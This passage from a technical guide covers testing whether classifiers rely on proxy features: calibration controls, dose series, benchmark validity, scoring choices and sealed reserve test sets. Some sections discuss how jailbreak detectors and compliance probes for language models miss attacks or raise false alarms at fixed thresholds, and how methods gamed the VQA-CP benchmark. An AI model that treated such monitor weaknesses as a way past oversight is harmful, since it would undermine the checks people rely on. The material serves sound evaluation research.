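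| Sound (proxy) | Trained without proxy, tested with it | Trained without proxy, tested without it | Trained with proxy, tested with it | Trained with proxy, tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause (laughter) | 0.801 | 0.899 | 0.943 | 0.868 |
| Dog (clock) | 0.821 | 0.856 | 0.791 | 0.797 |
| Bird (wind) | 0.845 | 0.762 | 0.889 | 0.713 |
| Car (male speech) | 0.813 | 0.807 | 0.897 | 0.767 |
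| Liquid (female speech) | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.847 | 0.579 |

Four of the classifiers trained with a proxy did significantly worse without it. The dog classifier did not, although a clock had accompanied the dogs throughout its training. An evaluator who assumed that this classifier relied on the clock would have wrongly blamed the test when the classifier passed.

The other classes' clips were identical in both tests, so the whole change comes from the target clips. Because the score is an average, it fell by only half as much as the share of target clips recognised. The liquid classifier's score fell by 0.268, so the share of liquid clips it recognised fell by about 54 percentage points.

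The concept control for birds, which was trained without wind, scored 0.083 higher on windy clips, so those clips were probably easier. Subtracting this from the proxy control's drop of 0.176 leaves 0.093. The same correction raises the drop for applause from 0.075 to 0.173. After correction, wind has the smallest effect of the four learned proxies instead of the second largest. This ranking is uncertain because each score has a margin of error of about 0.06. The correction also assumes that the extra sound makes clips harder or easier by the same amount for both classifiers.

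Bolaños and colleagues used these controls to test an automatic method for naming proxies. The method finds the moments in a clip that drive the classifier's decision, has six audio-language models describe them, and keeps the recurring descriptions that at least three models support. It named laughter and both kinds of speech, but for wind it produced only "continuous sound". It correctly didn't name the clock, and it named none of the planted proxies for the classifiers trained without them.

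It did produce "crowd noise" for the applause classifier trained without laughter. Of the 30 applause clips examined, 21 had crowd-related tags. A concept control may therefore have learned a proxy that its designer didn't remove.

### Raising the dose

Two controls show whether the suite can separate extremes, but most real classifiers rely only partly on a proxy. In a dose-response test, the evaluator trains a series of classifiers, each on data in which the proxy agrees with the label more often than in the last. The suite's score should show increasing reliance on the proxy across the series.

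A variation on the earlier two-feature example shows what to expect. The core feature x is still the label y plus noise, but the proxy is now a mark s, either +1 or −1, that equals y in a share p of the training examples. The log odds that y = +1 are then

2x + s ln(p/(1 − p)),

and the best training rule predicts +1 when this is positive. On reversed cases, where s = −y, it is right with probability Φ(1 − ½ ln(p/(1 − p))). On aligned cases the minus sign becomes a plus. A crossed test contains equal numbers of both.

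| Dose p | In-distribution accuracy | Crossed test | Reversed cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 75% | 87.3% | 80.7% | 67.4% |
| 90% | 93.0% | 72.1% | 46.1% |
| 99% | 99.0% | 54.8% | 9.7% |

Raising the dose from 50% to 75% lowers the rule's score by only about three points on the crossed test but by almost 17 on the reversed cases. An evaluator who reports only a crossed average could easily miss moderate reliance. Most of the change comes at high doses, so the evaluator should space the doses more closely there.

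In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on sets of real images in which 50%, 75% or 100% of the positive cases had the proxy. They edited the proxy into or out of each image in a balanced test set and measured how much the classifier's confidence changed. Their editing method, FastDiME, uses a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step. A separate classifier that recognises the proxy guides the process, and a mask confines the changes to a small region.

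The average size of the change rose with the dose in all four tasks (see the first three columns of figures below), but it wasn't zero at the balanced dose. This measure ignores direction, so it also counts any disturbance that the editing causes.

Weng and colleagues also report the direction of the change, which makes it possible to correct for the effect of editing itself. Suppose the proxy raises confidence by b, and editing an image, whether to add or remove the proxy, lowers it by e. Removing the proxy then lowers confidence by b + e, and adding it raises confidence by b − e. The average of b + e and b − e is b, the net effect in the last three columns.

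| Task (proxy) | Change, 50% dose | Change, 75% | Change, 100% | Net effect, 50% dose | Net effect, 75% | Net effect, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart (pacemaker) | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Collapsed lung (chest drain) | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Malignant skin lesion (ruler) | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Age (smile) | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.32 |

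The net effect is close to zero at the balanced dose and rises steadily. At that dose, confidence in the age task fell whether the method removed a smile or added one, so the editing itself probably lowered confidence.

AUROC on the unedited balanced images followed the dose less closely. For collapsed lungs it was 0.71, 0.73 and 0.65 as the dose rose, so the 75% dose looked harmless, much as the calculation for a crossed test would suggest. Weng and colleagues also warn that AUROC can't identify which of several correlated features is responsible. Editing is imperfect too, because the generator may alter signs of the disease along with the proxy. To reduce this risk in the medical tasks, Weng and colleagues trained the steering classifier only on images of diseased patients.

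A reversed test gives a steeper curve. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) predicted deaths in intensive care after adding an artificial feature, a copy of the label with some entries flipped. In the test region, 90% of the entries were flipped. When an average of 10%, 30% and 50% were flipped across the training regions, the AUROC was 0.305, 0.694 and 0.865, compared with 0.879 for a model trained without the feature. A rule using the feature alone would have scored 0.1, so even the model that scored 0.305 made some use of the medical data.

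The dose in the data doesn't fully determine how much the classifier relies on the artificial feature. The AUROC of 0.305 came from choosing among training runs by their performance in the training regions. Choosing by performance in another region, where the artificial feature was uninformative, gave an AUROC of 0.678 at the same dose. An evaluator should therefore use the same selection procedure throughout the series.

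Each dose also needs several training runs. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* reports that when two text features were about equally strong, about 40% of fine-tuned models collapsed and gave nearly every input the same label. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model relied on. It also reports that the number of counterexamples in training mattered rather than their share. A 90% dose in 1,000 examples, with 100 counterexamples, may therefore be much stronger than a 90% dose in 100,000 examples, with 10,000 counterexamples.

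### What a calibration failure means

If the proxy control passes, the evaluator should first check that it uses the proxy, since the dog classifier did not. If the control does use the proxy, the suite is faulty. The proxy may still predict the label in the shifted cells, a defect Salaudeen and colleagues found in many benchmarks, or wrong proxy labels may have put aligned cases among the reversed ones. Until the evaluator repairs those cells, a pass by the classifier under test is no evidence that it ignores the proxy.

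If the concept control fails, a failure by the classifier under test is not evidence that it uses a proxy. The cells may be too hard, which a comparison with the best achievable score can reveal. The shift may also have damaged the concept, or the control may have learned something other than the concept. In the feature-strength experiments, the researchers tried to teach the weaker feature by adding one of the two missing combinations to the training data. This worked on the remaining combination in 69% of cases, and most of the failures involved behaviours such as lying.

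Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, discuss how changing a recording to test a fake-speech detector can damage the concept itself. They argue that a new telephone channel degrades almost any detector, whereas changing a proxy should harm only detectors that use it. Filtering out some frequencies is an ambiguous test because it may remove genuine traces of speech synthesis. They consider changes to the silent parts of a recording much cleaner. Adding four seconds of silence or noise had the largest effect on their detectors.

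But those detectors take only about four seconds of audio. If the software added the silence at the start and then cut the recording to that length, almost no speech remained, and even a detector that used only synthesis traces would have failed. A concept control, trained on recordings with the silence trimmed from both classes, would show whether this happened.

If a score stays flat as the dose rises, usually either the cell is insensitive, like the crossed test at low doses, or the score has already reached its floor. If a score moves irregularly, the cause may be chance differences between training runs or something else that changed with the dose. For example, deleting counterexamples to strengthen a correlation also shrinks the training set, so the evaluator has to keep the set's total size fixed across doses.

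### Why benchmarks disagree

Public benchmarks need calibration too, because they can give contradictory results. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) examined eight benchmarks for comparing methods that reduce reliance on proxies. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and proxy that a classifier handles worst, such as waterbirds on land. Across 22 methods, scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ (photographs of objects in settings such as grass or water) were negatively correlated, and the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++.

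Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

1. ERM failure: ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, should produce a classifier that does much worse on some groups than on others.
2. Discriminative power: different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
3. Convergent validity: the benchmark should agree more with similar benchmarks than with dissimilar ones.

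To measure similarity, they train one model in the ordinary way and another that gives extra weight to rare groups. They then calculate

K = log [P(worst group's labels | reweighted model) / P(worst group's labels | ordinary model)].

A high K suggests that the proxy causes much of the difficulty. Bell and colleagues checked K with their own dose series. K rose when they strengthened the correlation between proxy and concept in Waterbirds and in CelebA, a dataset of faces. In Waterbirds, K also fell when they added noise to the backgrounds and rose when they added noise to the birds. A dose therefore depends on how easily a classifier can learn the proxy and the concept, as well as on how often the two coincide.

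In tests by Bell and colleagues, ImageNetBG, a benchmark of objects and backgrounds, met none of the requirements, and MultiNLI lacked convergent validity. K was 1.32 for Waterbirds but −0.47 for NICO++, where reweighting made the worst group's results worse. The proxy is probably not the main reason that NICO++ is hard, which may explain why the two benchmarks gave different results. Bell and colleagues still treat NICO++ as valid. Their first requirement is only that accuracy differs between groups, whatever the cause. A concept control would be a stricter test, because the difference should shrink if the proxy was uninformative in training.

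They advise calculating K for one's own dataset and using the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. This matched or beat two simpler ways of choosing a method on five of eight datasets, but the evidence for it is weak. Its gain over the better alternative was never more than 1.1 points, and on one dataset it lost 7.7 points. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 71.8% over the eight datasets, compared with 72.3% for always using the method with the best average across valid benchmarks.

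### Are planted proxies too easy?

A pasted tag is obvious and looks the same in every image, while a natural proxy may be a slight difference between scanners. A suite that exposes reliance on the tag might therefore miss reliance on the scanner. Some evidence supports this worry. Adebayo and colleagues' explanation methods worked better with tags than with blur. In the feature-strength experiments, replacing letters with digits throughout a text was among the strongest of 37 features, while lying and sycophancy were among the weakest.

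But those rankings concern which feature a classifier learns, not how easily a test exposes it. If a classifier relies entirely on a faint proxy, a cell that reverses that proxy will expose it just as well. The harder problems are that classifiers often rely on natural proxies only partly, and that evaluators may not know how to reverse them.

To check whether the suite can detect partial reliance on a proxy, the evaluator needs controls that rely on the proxy only weakly. The evaluator can lower the dose until the suite no longer separates the control from a classifier that uses the concept, and report that dose as the suite's limit. Making the planted mark fainter is a less dependable way to weaken a control. In the feature-strength experiments, making the losing feature more intense moved fine-tuned models towards it by about 3.7 units of log odds on average, but moved probes by only about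 0.2.

Evaluators can also control how strongly a naturally occurring proxy correlates with the label. Weng and colleagues did this by selecting real X-rays for training, so they did not have to paste pacemakers or chest drains into the images. Where selection isn't possible, an outside event may change the proxy. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for these natural interventions and give a pandemic as an example.

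Another option is to use natural proxies that researchers have documented. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns in MultiNLI without seeing the labels. They kept the patterns that predicted a label, rewrote examples to remove each pattern while preserving the meaning, and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. The method recovered the known biases towards negation and shared words. It confirmed that the language model BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and the related model RoBERTa on six. On a sentiment task, it found no pattern that the classifier used, and training against the candidate patterns brought no improvement.

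BERT used patterns associated with contradiction that did not affect RoBERTa, although both had learned from the same data. A classifier trained on a dataset with a documented proxy may therefore not use that proxy, so the evaluator has to verify that it does before treating it as a proxy control. The recovered biases are also well known, and the language model that proposed them may have been trained on text describing them, so recovering them is weaker evidence that the method would find an obscure proxy.

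## Scoring the results and keeping the suite unused

A suite that separates the known-rule classifiers can still mislead if the evaluator chooses the wrong score. In the sine-wave example, the variance rule is right only 50% of the time when the signal and the noise both double, because it flags every series. Yet its AUROC within that cell is about 0.998, the same as in training. Waves now have a sample variance of about 6 (standard deviation 0.566) and pure noise one of about 4 (standard deviation 0.4), so the AUROC is

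Φ((6 − 4)/√(0.566² + 0.4²)) = Φ(2.89) ≈ 0.998.

AUROC calculated separately for each cell hides any proxy that moves all the scores in that cell up or down together, because waves still score higher than noise from the same cell.

Accuracy shows that there is a problem here but not what it is. A version of the periodogram rule that assumes σ = 1, instead of using the true noise level, also flags every series in the doubled cell, even though it responds to the wave itself and only needs a higher threshold. The table compares the two rules on four scores.

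| Score | Variance rule | Periodogram rule assuming σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, both scales doubled | 50% | 50% |
| AUROC, both scales doubled | 0.998 | nearly 1 |
| AUROC, training cell and doubled cell pooled | 0.75 | 0.999 |
| AUROC, quieter positives and louder negatives | 0.002 | nearly 1 |

Pooling works because it also compares positives from one cell with negatives from the other. A quarter of the pairs compare an old wave (variance about 1.5) with new noise (variance about 4), and the variance rule gets almost all of these wrong. The periodogram rule gets nearly all of them right because the old wave usually still has the higher peak. It would get more of them wrong if the waves were fainter, so a low pooled AUROC doesn't prove that a classifier has learned a proxy either. The reversal in the last row separates the rules most clearly.

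Cells need the same class balance if their results are pooled. Otherwise a classifier can score higher by recognising which cell an example came from. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network benefited in this way from recognising the hospital, and its AUROC was higher on two hospitals' data combined than on either hospital's data alone.

### Scores at a fixed threshold

If a classifier will make decisions at a fixed threshold, its error rates at that threshold show how it will perform for users. The evaluator should report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, because a classifier with 50% accuracy may be flagging everything, flagging nothing or guessing. If users will reset the threshold in every new setting, AUROC within each cell is more relevant.

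The two kinds of score also diverge in practice. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) tested a breast-cancer classifier on three makes of scanner not used in its training. Its AUROC held up on all three, but its threshold no longer suited them. On one make, Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was 0.295. The researchers then adjusted the classifier's scores on that scanner's images to follow the same distribution as its scores on the old scanner's, without using any diagnoses, and the index rose to 0.651. On the other two makes the index hardly changed, even though the balance between sensitivity and specificity had shifted there too, because a gain in one rate had offset a loss in the other.

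A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch almost nothing. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a language model's safety training. They set each threshold to allow 5% false alarms. On Llama 3, one detector had an AUROC of 0.918 for a family of attacks but caught only 0.2% of them. If every attack scored above 92% of the harmless prompts and below the remaining 8%, the AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold allowing 5% false alarms would catch none. On Llama 2, the same detector caught 11.4% of these attacks when the actual false-alarm rate was 5.4%, and 100% when it was 7.6%.

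The data used to set the threshold also affects the results. When Tehabsim and colleagues set this detector's threshold on a curated collection of instructions, the detector falsely flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of real users' prompts, depending on the language model. The detector's reference examples included prompts from the same collection, and the collection's other prompts scored unusually low, which made the threshold too low. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a text-similarity check for AI agents. Its threshold gave no false alarms in 192 calibration cases, but on new templates and formats the check flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies from one model and 69 of 192 from another. Zero false alarms in 192 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%, so chance can't explain either increase.

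The evaluator must also fix the threshold without looking at the test labels. For Fomin's malicious-prompt probe, the best single threshold across the left-out datasets was 0.01, which gave an F1 of 0.848, compared with 0.793 at the usual 0.5. But choosing 0.01 required the labels of the left-out datasets, and nobody would have those labels for a new source.

### The worst cell and the direction of the errors

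An average over cells depends on which cells the evaluator included. The variance rule averages about 65% over the seven cells of the sine-wave table. An evaluator could raise that figure as high as they wanted by adding more cells like the square wave, where the proxy still works, but the worst cell would stay at 2%. The evaluator should therefore publish every cell and highlight the worst one.

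The lowest score among many cells tends to underestimate the classifier's true accuracy in that cell. Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 90% in each of 20 cells. With 100 examples per cell, its lowest score would average about 84% by chance alone, and with 1,000 per cell it would average about 88%. An evaluator can avoid this bias by naming in advance the cells where a proxy rule should fail, or by retesting the lowest-scoring cell on fresh examples.

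Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) handled small cells differently in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, by reporting the 95th percentile of false-alarm rates instead of the single worst rate. They built probes to detect breaches of written rules in 20 regulatory domains, such as data protection, and tested each probe in every other domain. The average AUROC across domains was 0.943, against 0.952 within a domain, so the probes seemed to transfer almost perfectly. But a threshold set for 5% false alarms in one domain gave a median of 7% in the others, and 26–31% at the 95th percentile of domain pairs.

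The evaluator should also report how often the classifier's errors match the class that the proxy suggests, as Gerigk and colleagues did with their shortcut rate. If a classifier errs at random among four classes, a third of its errors will match that class, so only a share well above a third is evidence that it uses the proxy.

With two classes, the evaluator needs to compare the error rate on reversed cases with the rate on aligned cases. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) describes HANS, a test of natural language inference that contains both kinds. One proxy it targets is the rule "if all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise, the premise implies it". This rule gives the right answer for the premise "The authors were supported by the tourists" and the hypothesis "The tourists supported the authors", but the wrong one for "The doctor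 visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". A classifier that follows the rule answers "implied" every time, so it gets almost all the aligned cases right and almost all the reversed ones wrong. Subtracting its error rate on aligned cases from its rate on reversed cases gives about 100 percentage points, whereas a classifier that guesses scores about zero.

### What an average over examples can hide

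Even a single cell can mix examples on which a proxy helps with examples on which it hurts. Salaudeen and colleagues developed OODSelect, the method behind their study of aggregation, to find the harmful ones without being told what the proxy is. It has three steps:

1. Train many different models on the same data and measure their in-distribution accuracy.
2. Record which of the shifted test examples each model classifies correctly.
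3. Choose a subset size, and search for the subset of that size on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worst relative to the others.

There are too many subsets to try every one, so OODSelect gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually. A penalty keeps the total weight near the chosen subset size. OODSelect uses 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose between the resulting subsets, and the remaining 20% to measure the correlation.

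Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to recognise whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth collection. Over the whole test set, the correlation between the models' accuracy on the first four collections and their accuracy on the fifth was 0.85. The table shows the correlation for subsets of the test set of three sizes.

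| Subset size | Selected by OODSelect | Random | Most often misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (14%) | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| 50,000 (70%) | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

(Elsewhere, the paper gives −0.60 for the subset of 55,000.)

A model can do worse than another on 70% of a test set and still score higher overall. Suppose a test set has 100 examples. On 70 of them, the weaker model gets 60 right and the stronger one gets 55. On the other 30, the weaker model gets 10 right and the stronger one gets 25. The stronger model wins by 80 to 70, entirely because of its large lead on the smaller group.

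One concern is that a search through so many subsets will always find one with a negative correlation, since for any two models that make different mistakes, someone could collect the examples that only the weaker one gets right. Salaudeen and colleagues address this by computing the correlations on models that played no part in the search. The correlations remain negative, though weaker, when those models belong to different families of network. They also report that rank correlations, which are less sensitive to a few unusual models, give similar results, and that subsets of different sizes overlap more than they would if chosen independently.

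The search sometimes finds only a small subset. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest subset with a correlation below −0.3 contained 250 of 3,929 images.

These controls make it unlikely that the X-ray result is an accident of particular models, but they are less informative about its cause. The final test used new models on the same images, so it doesn't show that new X-rays of the same kind would give the same result. Wrong labels could also produce a negative correlation, since a better model disagrees with them more often. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain the effect across 70% of a test set, but they could plausibly explain it in a subset as small as the one in PACS. The hardest 10,000 X-rays also had a negative correlation, so difficulty may account for part of the effect in small subsets.

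The method doesn't identify the proxy either. The selected X-rays differed somewhat from the rest in the patients' sex and race and in how often they showed medical devices, but when the researchers had AI models describe what the selected images had in common, the descriptions were unreliable. The abstract of the published version states only that the usual upward line "can be" an artefact of aggregation. Such a subset is mainly useful to an evaluator as a source of ideas for new cells.

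Pooling models can hide a reversal just as pooling examples can. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) retrained the last layer of ten networks on Camelyon17, the tissue samples from several hospitals. They varied the length of training and used a method that pushes models to rely on different features. For almost every network, some models gained accuracy at the new hospital but lost it in distribution. This pattern did not appear when the researchers plotted all ten networks together using one method and one length of training. They found similar trade-offs on four of five other datasets, and warn that a developer who always keeps the model with the best in-distribution score will miss the models that perform best under shift.

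### Repeating the training

McCoy and colleagues trained the language model BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, varying only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test data. On the HANS cases that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor" and "the lawyer", scores ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models, which found that the models that generalised and the models that relied on word overlap formed two separate groups in the space of possible weights.

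D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if its copies diverge in this way. In one of their examples, 1,000 simple models predicted eye pressure from genes. Many genetic variants occur together so often that they are nearly interchangeable as predictors, and the models differed in which ones they used. The models performed similarly on British test data, but the rank correlation between their performance on that data and on a non-British group was only 0.135.

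Underspecification differs from the case of the surgical ink, which every well-trained model is expected to use. Training the same classifier repeatedly helps to tell the two apart. If all 20 copies fail a reversal, the data or the training method probably favours the proxy. If nine fail and eleven pass, the training data didn't determine whether the classifier would learn the concept or the proxy.

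The number of training runs limits what an evaluator can conclude. If a share q of all runs learn the proxy, the chance that none of R runs does so is (1 − q)^R. With q = 20%, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of five runs learns the proxy, and it takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Adding test examples doesn't reduce it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that scores varied between identical training runs by about twice the usual sampling error. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), ten runs of one text classifier had an average accuracy of 69.7% with a standard deviation of 13.9 points.

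One run is enough to evaluate a single finished classifier, but claims about a method need many runs, all of them reported. Tehabsim and colleagues ran the jailbreak detector mentioned above with 50 random seeds for each of four language models. The seed released by the detector's developers ranked second on one model and first on the other three. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why, but a reader who saw only that seed's results would overestimate how well the detector usually performs.

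### Counting sources instead of examples

A test set with 10,000 examples from two generators provides good evidence about those two generators and very little about a third. Examples from one source resemble one another, so each new one adds less information than an example from a new source. Suppose each source supplies m of the n examples, and let ρ be the correlation between the results on two examples from the same source. The sample is then worth about

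n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent examples. With ρ = 0.05, 4,000 examples from four sources are worth only about 79. The same number from 40 sources are worth about 670. However many examples the four sources supply, the total can't exceed 4/0.05 = 80.

The generated time series show how wide the uncertainty can be. At the shortest length, the AUROCs of Soi and colleagues' classifier on three new generators ranged from 0.58 to 1.00, with an average of 0.84. A standard 95% interval for the average over all such generators, calculated from these three values, is 0.84 ± 0.57. This method is rough for a score that can't exceed 1, but results from three generators are clearly almost no help in predicting the score on a typical fourth.

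A test on only one new source cannot show how much results vary between sources. *Image-Level Data Augmentation for Radiomics-Based Classification* reports an AUROC of 0.881, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.00, for a cancer classifier trained on images from one manufacturer's scanners and tested on 13 patients scanned on another's. The interval accounts for the small number of patients but not for variation between manufacturers. The researchers treat the result as exploratory. It also calls for caution because it was the highest among the combinations of methods they tried, which scored between 0.30 and 0.88 on those patients.

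When test examples share a request, an episode or a source, that shared element is the unit to count. Tehabsim and colleagues found that all the prompts in one set of 500 attacks contained the same harmful request and differed mainly in the string of characters added to it. They built 850 attacks with different requests and found about the same detection rates, which the original set could not have shown. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) recommends calculating uncertainty for a robot's task by resampling whole episodes, since neighbouring steps come from the same attempt. An evaluator can resample whole sources in the same way, although the result is still unreliable with only three or four sources.

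### How researchers came to exploit VQA-CP

A suite loses its value as developers adapt to it. The best-documented case is VQA-CP, a test of visual question answering, in which models answer questions about pictures. Models had learned to guess the answer from a question's first words because, for example, most questions beginning "Is there a" had the answer "yes". VQA-CP therefore redistributes an existing dataset so that the most common answer to each type of question differs between training and test.

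Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that most methods developed for VQA-CP relied on knowing how the test had been made. Answers that were common in training were rare in the test, and vice versa, so a model could do well by reversing its preferences. To demonstrate this, they wrote a program that ignores the picture, reads the first words of the question, and picks an answer at random, favouring those that were rare for such questions in training. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of this program, an ordinary network, and the same network with its preferred answer always removed. The in-distribution scores come from 8,000 questions held out from the training set.

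| Method | Yes/no, shifted | Number, shifted | Other, shifted | Yes/no, in distribution | Number, in distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 79.5 | 49.6 |
| Network without its top answer | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 | 44.1 | 25.0 |
| Inverted random answers | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 55.4 | 11.1 |
| Best earlier method for each type | 72.8 | 31.1 | 47.2 | – | – |

Random answers beat every earlier method on yes/no and number questions but failed completely on the remaining questions, which have too many possible answers for random guessing to work. Teney and colleagues recommend concentrating on those questions.

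VQA-CP came without a validation set, so most researchers also used the test set to choose their settings and decide when to stop training. This would inflate the scores on any test. If 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 70%, the best will score about 74% on a 500-example test by luck. Under a shift, the inflation can be much larger, because settings that do equally well in distribution can differ widely on the shifted test. Choosing between them by test score favours whichever setting suits that shift, even if nobody intended to exploit it.

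Inverted guesses do badly on in-distribution data, so in-distribution scores should have revealed them. But researchers usually measured those scores after retraining their model on the original dataset, where "yes" and "no" are about equally common. Inverted guesses then got 64.1% of yes/no questions right and ordinary random guesses got 65.6%, which is too close to reveal the inversion. The evaluator has to test one trained model, with the same settings, on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data.

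### Keeping part of the suite in reserve

These problems suggest some rules for anyone who builds a suite.

1. Divide the suite before using it. Developers can use one part freely, and the evaluator keeps the rest in reserve. The reserve needs different shifts as well as new examples, because a trick like inverting the answers works just as well on new examples of the same shift. If the development cells swap the corners of the stars and moons, a reserve cell could place both shapes along the edges.
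2. Publish the definition of the concept and the scoring rules, but keep back the proxies that the reserve tests, the direction of each shift and the generator's settings. A published cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the files, lets the evaluator prove later that the reserve hasn't changed.
3. Fix the thresholds, the main score, the cells of interest and the number of training runs before opening the reserve.
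4. Use each reserve set once. As soon as a result influences a decision about the classifier, that set becomes development data, and the next version needs another one.
5. Keep a record of every run, including abandoned ones, and publish a reserve set when it retires.

Sadhu and colleagues followed part of this plan. They used their test data once, and they decided in advance how far their probe had to beat simple baselines. The probe fell short, and they reported that. If they had chosen the criterion afterwards, they could easily have found one that the probe met.

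Outsiders can't check a sealed test set for artefacts, so someone independent of the developers has to run the artefact-only rules and the known-rule classifiers on it. The set still counts as unused after these checks, provided that the results don't reach the people building the classifier. If the evaluator wants to reuse a shift, the final report to the developers should be brief. They could train on a list of the failed cases, and even a score for each cell would show them which proxy to work on.

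### Pretrained models that may have seen the test

Many classifiers now start from a model that someone else trained on a large part of the internet, which may include the test data. The evaluator then can't be sure that a shifted test set differs from the training data. Salaudeen and colleagues met this problem when they tested vision-language models, which connect pictures with text, on the subsets that OODSelect had found. The negative correlations disappeared, and the new ones ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against reading this as robustness. The models had not been trained on the experiment's usual training sets, so the ordinary and shifted tests may have been equally unfamiliar to them. It is also possible that the models had trained on the public datasets, which would make both tests familiar.

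Having test items in the pretraining data can help a classifier even if their labels were not included. For example, if the true sentences in a test come from an encyclopedia and the evaluator made up the false ones, a probe for true statements might learn to detect whether a sentence was in the language model's pretraining data. A language model can also learn which answers score well if its pretraining data includes a published description of the suite.

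The safest examples to hold in reserve are those the evaluator made or collected after the pretraining data ends and never put online. The relevant date is the model's last update, which may be later than the advertised cutoff. Sending the examples to a model on another company's servers also discloses them, so the evaluator should run the model locally or get an agreement that the company won't keep them.

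If only public data exist, the evaluator can estimate the effect of exposure by making a fresh set with the same procedure and comparing two models, one trained before the public set appeared and one after. Suppose the newer model scores 90% on the public set and 75% on the fresh one, while the older model scores 70% and 68%. The older model's results suggest that the fresh set is about two points harder. If that extra difficulty affects both models equally, the other 13 points of the newer model's drop are probably due to exposure.

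## What a pass and a failure establish

If a classifier passes every cell of a sealed suite, and the known-rule classifiers behaved as expected on that suite, the pass excludes the rules that would have failed, such as position and white-pixel count for the stars and moons. The classifier could still be using any rule that would also have passed.

There are always more rules that agree with shape on every tested picture than anyone can list. If every figure in the suite is white, one such rule is "go by shape if the figure is white and by position if it is red". Adding red figures excludes that rule, but not the same rule with green in place of red. Even if only 1,000 possible pictures remained untested, there would be 2^1000 ways to label them, and each would give a different such rule.

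### Green and grue

The same problem affects all reasoning from examples. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated it with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so every one has also been grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first statement implies that an emerald first examined after t will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue. Anyone could define infinitely many such words, each leading to a different prediction (*Nelson Goodman*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

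Whether the definition of "grue" mentions a time depends on which words a language treats as basic, so the mention of a time is not a good reason to reject it. If a language had "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before t, otherwise green) as basic words, its speakers would have to mention t to define "green". Goodman argued that people prefer "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that they have used it in many more past predictions.

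That answer doesn't help much with a neural network, which doesn't share people's habits. Shape was the entrenched choice for the stars and moons, but the network learned position. An evaluator therefore can't dismiss a rule just because it is awkward to put into words. For example, a network may easily learn a slight difference in brightness along the top edge of an X-ray, even though it is awkward to describe.

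### Which passes count as evidence

In *Can Scientific Theories Be Warranted with Severity?* (2021), the philosopher Deborah Mayo answers the objection that a theory might be right about every experiment so far and wrong everywhere else. She calls a rival hypothesis "rigged" if it is defined to agree with any result that the main hypothesis passes. Anyone who took such rivals seriously would also have to reject every true hypothesis, however thoroughly people had tested it.

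No behavioural test could expose a classifier that uses shape in whatever cases the evaluator tests and position everywhere else, so an evaluator can reasonably set that possibility aside. But a few red figures would expose a classifier that uses shape for white figures and position for red ones, so the evaluator has to either test for that rule or acknowledge that it wasn't tested.

Mayo's standard for positive evidence is severity. *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025) states that data are evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a test that probably would have found it false if it were. A severe test may also support only part of a hypothesis. Arthur Eddington's eclipse observations agreed with Einstein's law of gravity but did not establish Einstein's whole theory, because other theories predicted the same law.

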